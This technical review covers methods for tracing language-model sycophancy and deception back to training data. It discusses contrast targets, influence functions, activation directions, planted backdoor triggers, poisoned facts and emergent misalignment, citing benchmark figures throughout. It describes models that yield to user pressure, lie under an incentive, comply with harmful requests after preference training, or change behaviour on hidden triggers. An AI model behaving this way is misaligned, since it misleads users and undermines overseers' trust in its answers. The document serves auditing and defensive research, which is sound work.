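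For models that already know a lot from pretraining, careful selection may not be worth the extra time. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained chat models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on preferences between their own responses. Their selection method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gaps. It barely improved win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with random pairs in one setting but held steady with selected ones. The random runs varied greatly between seeds, so the benefit came from avoiding occasional collapses.

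## Tracing sycophantic answers to training data

Preference labels that favour agreement can make a chat model sycophantic, but so can earlier training stages and preference pairs that look neutral. To find the data responsible, an auditor needs a target that separates agreeing with the user from being wrong. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney after a user suggests it, the auditor also needs to ask the question without the suggestion. The model is sycophantic if it then answers "Canberra", but mistaken if it still says Sydney.

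### A contrast between two prompts

Let $x$ be a neutral question, $x_u$ the same question with the user's view added, and $v$ the answer the user suggests. The contrast target is the log-odds of agreeing with the user's view when it is in the prompt, minus the log-odds of the same answer when it is not:

$$C = \ln\frac{P(v\mid x_u)}{1-P(v\mid x_u)} \;-\; \ln\frac{P(v\mid x)}{1-P(v\mid x)}.$$

The contrast is an answer target defined as the difference between two margins. An influence function is linear in the target's gradient, so a training example's score for the contrast is its score for the first margin minus its score for the second. Computing this score takes about as much work as two ordinary queries.

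Suppose a model can answer only "Canberra" or "Sydney". It gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 on a neutral prompt and 0.2 after the user suggests Sydney. The log-odds of "Sydney" rise from −1.39 to 1.39, a contrast of 2.77. The entropy is 0.500 nats in both cases, so the entropy contrast is zero even though the model's preferred answer has changed.

The entropy contrast also ranks training data badly. At these probabilities, a small increase in the log-odds of "Sydney" raises the neutral prompt's entropy and lowers the other prompt's at the same rate, 0.222 nats per unit of log-odds. The entropy contrast therefore responds to the sum of an example's effects on the two prompts' log-odds, while sycophancy depends on the difference between them. The table shows three hypothetical training examples, with values calculated from the definitions.

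| Training example | Change in log-odds of "Sydney", neutral | Change with user's view | Change in contrast | Change in entropy contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel page that calls Sydney the capital | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.044 |
| Chat in which the assistant adopts a user's guess | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.022 |
| Chat in which the assistant says Canberra, then gives in to a user who insists on Sydney | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | 0 |

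The last chat is the clearest lesson in sycophancy, and the entropy contrast gives it no score at all.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use nearly the same quantity to measure models, though not to score training data. They call it the push, and define it as how much a suggestion reduces the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one. The push equals the contrast when there are only two possible answers, but it leaves out any other options.

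In their results, just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect on models that a professor's endorsement of it had. If the neutral prompt is a bare question, the contrast could therefore pick out data that taught the model to repeat words from its prompt. Using the bare mention as the neutral prompt instead subtracts that effect.

If the user objects after the model has answered, the effect of the objection has to be measured against a neutral reply, because the model may change its answer without any pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) placed a verdict on a moral question in the model's earlier turn, followed by a user reply. Even when that reply applied no pressure, OLMo-3 7B at the end of its first pretraining stage gave the opposite verdict an average probability of 0.46.

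### The training stage at which sycophancy appears

Researchers often blame sycophancy on preference training, the stage that teaches a model to produce responses people or other models prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this with three benchmarks on three models whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal. Perez measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion (50% is neutral), and ELEPHANT measures how often it validates users or avoids telling them something unwelcome. The table gives sycophancy rates in percent.

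| Benchmark | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
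| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on Perez, came from the reinforcement learning after preference training. The base models' high SycEval rates may overstate their sycophancy, because SycEval has no neutral second message and so also counts answers that would have changed without any pressure.

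Yao and colleagues explain part of the wider disagreement by distinguishing between moving towards a claim in the prompt and dropping a stated answer because the user objected. All the base models they tested already did the first, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. The second was largely absent from base models and appeared after post-training. Huang and Cai, who followed 741 checkpoints of 30 models, instead found both behaviours before post-training in most cases. An important difference is that Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers the models had chosen, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts the researchers had written themselves.

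Huang and Cai also found that a model's average tendency to yield to pressure can form long before it becomes fixed which questions it yields on most. They predicted how strongly a released model would yield on each question from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added that checkpoint's responses to pressure. On moral questions paired with an opposing opinion, adding the responses to pressure from the model's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the remaining error. Adding those from a differently trained model with the same base removed at most 44%, and adding those from the base model removed at most 15%. An auditor should therefore choose queries on which the audited model gives way, because a related model may be sycophantic on different ones.

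### Scoring datasets against a sycophancy direction

Yang and colleagues then used a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading or writing text, to look for the responsible datasets. They took 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and paired each with two answers, one agreeing with the user and one not. The answers differed only in their final letter. The sycophancy direction was the average difference between the activations at that letter.

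To check the direction, they added it to the activations while the model answered 20 new prompts, such as a request to praise a bad wedding toast. A language model rated the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100. At the layers later used to score data, the strongest positive setting raised the average rating from 23.0 to 49.5 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3. They also tested three random directions of the same size at one layer. A single random direction changed a model's average rating by up to 7 points, and the average effect of the three was at most 4 points.

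In a multiple-choice check, strong positive steering made the models answer "Agree" more often, even when siding with the user required "Disagree". The direction therefore captures some general inclination to say "agree" as well as sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs (2026)* reports that a search for a direction behind giving in to pushback failed in both models, which is another reason for caution.

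Yang and colleagues scored each training example by averaging the activations over its response and measuring how far the average lay along the direction. Fine-tuning and preference examples had similar average scores for two of the three models, and preference examples scored somewhat higher for OLMo 3. But fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. The top dataset consisted of maths problems about invented people for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and summaries of messages for SmolLM3.

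A typical high-scoring example is a question about how much Mr. Johnson will spend taking three children to a swimming pool, with a response that begins to add up the cost and flatters no one. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the score may partly reflect tone.

Projecting an example onto a direction measures association, not the effect of removing it from training. The score describes the finished model's activations when it processes the example. It does not account for the example's training gradient, or for whether the rest of the data would have produced the same behavior. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not establish causes, and they did not retrain any model without the high-scoring datasets. In *Concept Influence*, filtering by similar scores reduced sycophancy more than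 filtering by influence functions did, but that experiment used fine-tuning data known to cause misalignment.

Comparing average scores may also understate the role of preference data. Preference training uses the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and Yang and colleagues found that the chosen ones scored higher for all three models.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

An experiment that directly changed the preference data suggests that this difference is a cause. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model to make chosen responses more likely relative to rejected ones. They used 1,000 questions that every model first answered correctly, and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer after the user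 objected. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for the same model at the same stage. Their rebuttals proposed a specific wrong answer, often with invented evidence, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to 60.5% of them. Blank and colleagues' main test used objections that named no alternative answer, which left more room for an increase. Both studies found that Tülu 3's original preference training slightly reduced sycophancy.

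In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

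The pairs looked harmless. Only 4% of the dataset was multi-turn, and a text search found 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's stance, so the data did not reward open agreement either.

Blank and colleagues next tried to filter the cause of sycophancy out of the training data. They ranked pairs by how closely the activation difference between the two responses matched the change that DPO had made to the model. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 pairs with this method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy.

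The ranking could still be right despite that failure. The dataset has about 260,000 pairs, so about 200,000 remained, and Blank and colleagues found that a random 75,000 were enough to produce the full effect. Training on a small selected set is a better test. The researchers chose 25,000 pairs with another method, which favours pairs whose chosen response becomes relatively more likely when the model is told to be sycophantic. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, these pairs produced no more sycophancy than a random 25,000.

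An auditor who reads the top-ranked examples could therefore find nothing suspicious and wrongly clear the dataset. If the 260,000 pairs contributed equally to a rise of 2 in the contrast, deleting the top 1,000 would lower the contrast by less than 0.01, which noise between training runs could easily hide. The auditor should also total the scores by source, such as the model that wrote each response, and test a source by replacing it and retraining.

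Another approach describes the whole dataset instead of ranking its parts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a prompt that reproduces the effect of training on a dataset. It recovered prompts that reflect hidden traits in preference data. But the preference pairs had been selected to carry those traits, so the result may not extend to data like OLMo 3's.

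### Whether models give way when they are unsure

The contrast measures how strongly a user's view moves a model, but whether the answer changes also depends on how firmly the model held it. Yao and colleagues found that, within a model, the effect of "I think the answer is B" varied by at most a factor of two or three between loosely and firmly held answers, while the initial lead of the model's answer varied much more. The answer changes only if the effect exceeds the lead, so changes were far more common for loosely held answers.

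Giving way when unsure can be reasonable. For a Bayesian with two possible answers, a user's claim adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting point. The contrast of 2.77 in the Canberra example would be justified if users were right 16 times out of 17. Models seem to give way more than a Bayesian would. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, in a way that Bayesian updating does not explain. *BASIL* (2025) measures both how far a model's beliefs shift and whether the shift takes them further from the Bayesian answer.

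In conversation, confidence does less to keep a model from abandoning its answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions and then objected without giving a reason. The probability a model had assigned to its first answer predicted, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, whether it would abandon a correct answer. Yet Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90% probability, compared with 13.6% of all its correct answers. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, when the user named an alternative, the post-trained OLMo-2 models abandoned all of their most firmly held answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct abandoned about a quarter of its own.

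Larger models show a similar mixture. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled conversations with eleven frontier models. Pressure had several times more effect on questions where a model was nearly undecided, but questions on which the model was certain made up about half of the most affected cases.

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes cases where a model follows the user because it doesn't know the answer from cases where it abandons an answer it knows. With a Llama model, 41–42% of trials were of the first kind and 23–32% were of the second. With a GPT model, the figures were 14–15% and 17–19%. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) likewise found that models tend to keep their answer when they can check the user's claim, and to follow the user when checking takes a lot of effort and they have no verified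 answer.

Changing an answer can also improve it. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Lee's objections led Qwen3-4B to correct 12.3% of its wrong answers. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes giving in without new information from correcting an error when given evidence. By computing the contrast separately for the two cases, an auditor can avoid deleting data that taught the model to respond to evidence.

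### How pressure changes calibration

User pressure can make a model's answers worse but its confidence estimates better. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked models to forecast how conversations would end. When every suggestion from the user was wrong, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model, but the squared error of the confidence estimates also fell, by 7 to 10 points. One likely reason is that the researchers refitted the estimates separately for each rate of correct suggestions. If users are always wrong and the model usually follows them, its errors become easy to predict.

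The result also depends on the measure of confidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) recorded several measures in the same conversations. After one further message from the user, calibration error fell for stated confidence, rose for the probability of the answer text, and barely changed for P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. But when a user persuaded Qwen2.5-7B to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85, so the model was repeating an answer it rated as probably false. P(True) might therefore help an auditor distinguish compliance from a real change in the model's assessment.

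Overall calibration is a poor way to detect sycophancy. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model to be sycophantic raised its expected calibration error by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant.

### Finding missing knowledge

A confidence target could help when a model adopts a user's suggestion because it had too little confidence in the correct answer. The log-odds of the suggested answer under pressure are the neutral log-odds plus the contrast, so an auditor can trace each separately. Training data that raise the contrast make the model more deferential, while a stronger correct answer in the neutral prompt, which other data can produce, is harder to change. If the model had given Canberra a neutral probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the same contrast of 2.77 would have lowered it only to 0.86, and the model would still have answered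 Canberra.

For a question with two answers, entropy in the neutral prompt ranks training examples in the same order as the margin, apart from sign. Posterior variance adds information because it can differ between answers with the same probability. At a probability of 0.8, it is high if the model was trained on few relevant pages and low if it was trained on many conflicting ones. Only the first case suggests that the topic needs more data.

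Attribution can only credit pages that were in the training set. Information loss can show how few existing examples support an answer, and information gain can suggest which new documents would reduce uncertainty most. Neither score depends on labels, so someone must still check that the documents are correct.

Researchers could test the diagnosis by fine-tuning a model on the missing facts and measuring its neutral lead, contrast and rate of flips on related questions. If the lead grows and flips become rarer while the contrast stays the same, the model was flipping because it lacked knowledge. If the lead grows but the model still flips, as the post-trained OLMo-2 models did on their firmest answers, researchers should look for the data that trained it to defer.

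## Tracing deceptive behaviour to training data

A false answer can be a lie, an honest mistake or a guess, and an auditor needs to know which before looking for the data responsible. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. They take the model's belief to be the answer it consistently gives to neutral questions about the same fact. An honest mistake is a false answer that the model believes. A guess is what *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* calls a confabulation, a wrong answer that can change with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed.

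Suppose a travel company's instructions give a model a reason to present Sydney as Australia's capital. The table compares four hypothetical models that can answer only "Canberra" or "Sydney".

| Model | P(Sydney), neutral prompt | P(Sydney), with incentive | Entropy with incentive (nats) | Change in log-odds of "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Lying | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 6.95 |
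| Mistaken | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |

Entropy distinguishes a guess from a lie or a mistake, but not a lie from a mistake. The log-probability of "Sydney" when the incentive is present is also the same for the lie and the mistake, so using it as the attribution target would credit both the pages that teach a false fact and the conversations that teach a model to lie for a sale.

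Checking answers against the facts does not measure lying. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Under their definition, a model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney but says "Canberra" under pressure is lying, even though its statement is true.

### Stated belief in a false answer

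Entropy is also a problem in practice because, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes, a model can produce nonsense with low entropy, and a trained refusal such as "I don't know" has low entropy too.

Asking a model to rate its answers can help identify deceptive ones. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate each answer twice, once for how likely it was to be correct (belief) and once for how firmly they could defend it (commitment). A separate model read their reasoning and flagged deceptive responses. On two benchmarks, without being told to say anything false, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash rated their commitment higher than their belief on average for deceptive responses, but not for others. Low stated belief identified the deceptive responses with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.88, better than average token probability did.

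This signal can fail when a model has been trained to give the false answer. Asad and colleagues also tested models trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. The average stated belief in the false answers was 0.84 for one of these models and 0.87 for another. Their answers change with the trigger, as a lie changes with an incentive, but their stated beliefs look like those of a mistaken model. An auditor should therefore record both the change in the answer and the stated belief.

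### Targets that measure the gap

The last column of the first table gives a target that comes closer to deception. It is the log-odds of a false statement with an incentive in the prompt, minus the log-odds of the same statement without one. This has the same form as the sycophancy contrast, with an incentive in place of the user's view.

Ren and colleagues exclude prompts that claim new evidence, because these could change what the model believes. They also exclude obviously fictional scenes, because a false statement there may not deceive anyone. Even with a well-chosen prompt, the contrast could credit ordinary instruction data that taught the model to play whatever role its prompt describes. Subtracting the effect of a prompt that gives the model the same role but no reason to lie would reduce this problem.

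Log-odds suit short statements, but lies in conversation can take many forms. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used a target that works with free text. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For each question they sampled ten replies $y_i$ and had a language model rate them. With ratings $s_i$ that are higher for worse replies, the target has the form

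$$\phi = \sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})\,\ln P(y_i\mid x).$$

Subtracting the average rating $\bar{s}$ gives bad replies positive weights and good replies negative ones. A training example scores zero if it makes all ten replies more likely by the same amount, perhaps by teaching the model to write advice. For deception, the ratings could record whether each reply contradicts the model's neutral answer, though Paulo and colleagues did not try this.

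The target was tested by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made 45% of its replies misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. Each condition used 12 training runs, so the effects are unlikely to be noise from a single seed.

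The scores did not transfer well between models. On the career and educational advice, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from two seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. An auditor should therefore compute the scores on the model under investigation.

### Influence on an internal direction

Another kind of target ignores the words of a reply and measures a direction in the model's activations. *Concept Influence* proposes this because the loss on a single reply can pick out training examples that merely share its vocabulary. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer and $v$ a direction linked to a behaviour. The target is the activation along that direction, $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, and the influence score becomes

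$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score means that extra weight on the example strengthens the concept. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, which reverses this meaning.

The paper then derives two cheaper scores. It first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, each parameter gradient is an activation gradient multiplied by a matrix that relates parameters to activations. Replacing the product of the two matrices with the identity as well leaves

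$$-v^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

A step that lowers the loss moves the activations from those of the model's own response towards those of the training response. The score is therefore roughly the difference between the two along $v$, which the paper calls the projection difference. The vector filter leaves out the model's own response and uses only the training response's activation along $v$. Yang and colleagues used this kind of score to rank datasets for sycophancy.

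The vector filter and the projection difference both take little compute, but they can rank training responses differently. Suppose one training response has an activation of 5 along the direction, and the model's own response to the same prompt also has 5. Another training response has an activation of 3, and the model's own response to that prompt has −1. The vector filter ranks the first training response higher, although the model already responds that way. The projection difference ranks the second higher, by 4 to 0.

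Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference, 1,170 with the full method and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time spent computing the inverse Hessian.

The formula could miss some training data that teaches a model to deceive, a problem the paper does not discuss. Activations at one layer depend only on the parameters up to that layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the experiments used a direction at layer 20 of 28. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so an example gets no credit for changing the last eight layers. If a model represented the truth at layer 20 and turned it into a false statement in a later layer, the data that taught the later step could score zero.

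### Filtering for "evil" and sycophancy

The four datasets in the filtering experiments contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples under each method and retrained the models. A language model then rated the retrained models for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100. For the gradient methods, the queries were replies in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait most strongly.

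| Model | Trait | Comparison with ordinary influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Evil | The full concept method was best on all four datasets |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | The full method and the projection difference were better on all four; the projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice |
| Llama3.1-8B | Evil | The direction-based methods were better overall |
| Llama3.1-8B | Sycophancy | The direction-based methods were better overall; the vector filter worked especially well on opinions and medical advice |

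A small part of the data could have a large effect. *Concept Influence* reports an evil score of about 1% after training Qwen on all the insecure code data, and about 10% after training only on a subset with high scores. Llama did not become misaligned on that dataset, so it can't be used to test filtering there. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find harmful examples in the maths data, which differ most from the questions used to measure the trait.

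The concept target also found more relevant groups of training examples, which the researchers formed with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. For one query, a reply about violent revenge that mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions favoured groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the concept target favoured groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

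On real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, the score that takes the least compute did best. Training Qwen2-7B on all the conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training it on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, but an evil score of 0.8.

### How close these traits are to deception

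"Evil" and sycophancy are proxies for deception. Openly recommending violence is not deceptive, and a model trained on wrong medical advice may treat it as true. Insecure code is closer to deception, because a user who asks for a working website can receive code with a hidden flaw. But the ratings measured malice in replies to other questions and did not compare those replies with the model's neutral answers.

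A direction for lying could replace the direction for evil, but it might measure how unlikely a statement is instead. Researchers usually derive such a direction from a set of true and false statements, and the false ones also tend to be less likely text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds questions with an instruction to give the opposite of the true answer, to keep a detector from relying on likelihood or on whether the model obeyed. An auditor who used a direction that tracked likelihood would credit training data that made a sentence improbable, whether or not the data taught the model to lie.

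Changing a feature's activation does not always change whether a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) adjusted features while a model lied about its role in a game. Some lies changed form and some answers broke down, but the deception often remained. The paper suggests that the features' labels may have been wrong. An auditor should test a feature's direction this way before using computation to trace it to training data.

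### Tracing persona features to web pages

The traits might also come from pretraining, before the model sees any bad advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these traits in four open models. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on harmless advice and found that the harmful data strengthened features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adding one such feature to Gemma 3 27B's activations made 62% of its replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had a comparable effect.

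Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the harmful features. The top pages often described villains, domination or abuse, though the sarcasm features responded to a sarcastic style across many subjects. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the pages came from a similar public collection, and nobody knows whether the models were trained on these pages.

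Fine-tuning on the pages did not reproduce the behaviour:

| Fine-tuning data for Gemma 3 27B | Highest misalignment rate | Incoherent replies in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Top pages, reformatted as replies | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New question-and-answer pairs based on the top pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Pairs based on random pages reached only 4.0% at the learning rate that had given 10.4%, so the subject of the pages mattered as well as the format.

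Fine-tuning on the unedited top pages strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases, but the resulting models often produced text like a web page instead of answering. Training data can therefore shift an internal feature as predicted without producing the behaviour the feature was meant to represent. Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational, and say that testing it directly would mean adding or removing such pages during pretraining.

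### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

The method compares two differences in activations. The first is between the model's responses after preference training and its responses before, averaged over 150 harmful prompts. The second is between the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair. A pair scores highly if the two differences point the same way. Many of the highest-scoring pairs rewarded complying with an offensive request over refusing it.

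| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses after retraining |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the top-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove responses from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Scoring all 378,000 pairs with the activation score cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model judge. The gradient method and the judge did better when the fewest pairs were removed, but the activation score did better when more were removed. Blank and colleagues later tried the same approach to filter out sycophancy, without success.

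A model can comply with a harmful request without deceiving the user. For example, one test prompt asks for a false rumour about a competitor, and the user knows the rumour is false. Ren and colleagues would still count text meant to mislead other readers as a lie. To study deception of the user, an auditor could build the first difference from dishonest and honest answers to the same incentive prompt, a test the Goodfire experiments did not include.

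### Data behind unwarranted certainty

A confidence target is most useful when a false answer is a mistake rather than a lie. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital with near certainty even in response to a neutral prompt, entropy or posterior variance at that prompt could help find the data that made it so sure. When a model lies, its answer to the neutral prompt is already correct, and making the model more certain of that answer might not stop the lying.

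Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate their training examples and found that the influential ones tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong. The ratings correlated only moderately with influence, and choosing data by rating changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The ratings also measure the tone of the training text, which can differ from the text's effect on the model's entropy.

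Commitment is another possible target, because it may affect whether people act on a lie. Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt. In 78% of comparisons, readers said they would be more likely to follow the answer with higher stated commitment. Fine-tuning Qwen on nearly 22,000 misaligned choices raised its stated commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but hardly changed its stated belief. The training data contained no confidence ratings, so a search for explicit statements of confidence would have missed the cause. Attribution targeting stated commitment might show which choices contributed most.

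### Data behind a narrow trigger

Some deceptive behaviour could depend on a rare trigger, and ordinary influence scores can miss the training examples that produced it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted two kinds of bad data in fine-tuning sets. One trained the model on a false fact, that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. The other trained it to change its response when the prompt began with "TY". The table shows, for Llama-2-7B, what share of each method's top ten examples were planted.

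| Method | False fact | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.759 | 0.053 |
| TracIn | 0.722 | 0.038 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Influence functions ranked planted examples of the false fact near the top, but only about a third of the 100 planted examples appeared in their top 100. They did no better than chance on the trigger. The method that succeeded compares examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the loss gradient for the internal state at the first token of the response. It uses no confidence target. Similarity between activations was also enough to find nearly all the poisoned images in the earlier backdoor test.

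*Concept Influence* includes a small test in which finding the relevant features does not require knowing the trigger. The researchers trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text after a deployment tag, then looked for internal features that appeared only through this training. Using these features as targets, they ranked the planted examples with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. The hostile text was open and repetitive, so the result may not extend to a model that lies plausibly.

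Information loss could help in a different way, by showing that a behaviour depends on few examples. Suppose 250 training examples have the same gradient as a triggered query and no other example affects it. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, removing all 250 raises the entropy by $\tfrac12\ln 251$, or 2.76 nats. If 5,000 other examples had the same gradient, removing the 250 would raise it by only 0.02 nats. A large loss from removing a small set could therefore suggest that the behaviour depends mainly on that set, but a harmless rare fact would produce just as large a loss. The auditor would also need a query that contains the trigger.

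No published experiment appears to have used retraining to test a confidence target for deception, or for other language model behaviours. The closest work adds known bad data and measures the effect. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that honesty fell by more than 20% when misaligned examples made up just 1% of ordinary fine-tuning data. On a separate deception benchmark, clear effects appeared at 2% for Qwen2.5-7B and at about 30% for Llama3.1-8B.

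Researchers could adapt this design to compare targets by fine-tuning a model on pages that teach one false fact and on conversations in which an assistant lies about another to make a sale. The incentive contrast should rank the sales conversations highest, while the neutral log-odds of the first false fact should rank the pages highest. Researchers could then remove each set, retrain several times, and measure the model's neutral answers, its answers under the incentive, and its stated belief. A confidence target would be worth adding if it found planted examples that both answer targets missed and removing those examples changed the model's certainty as predicted.
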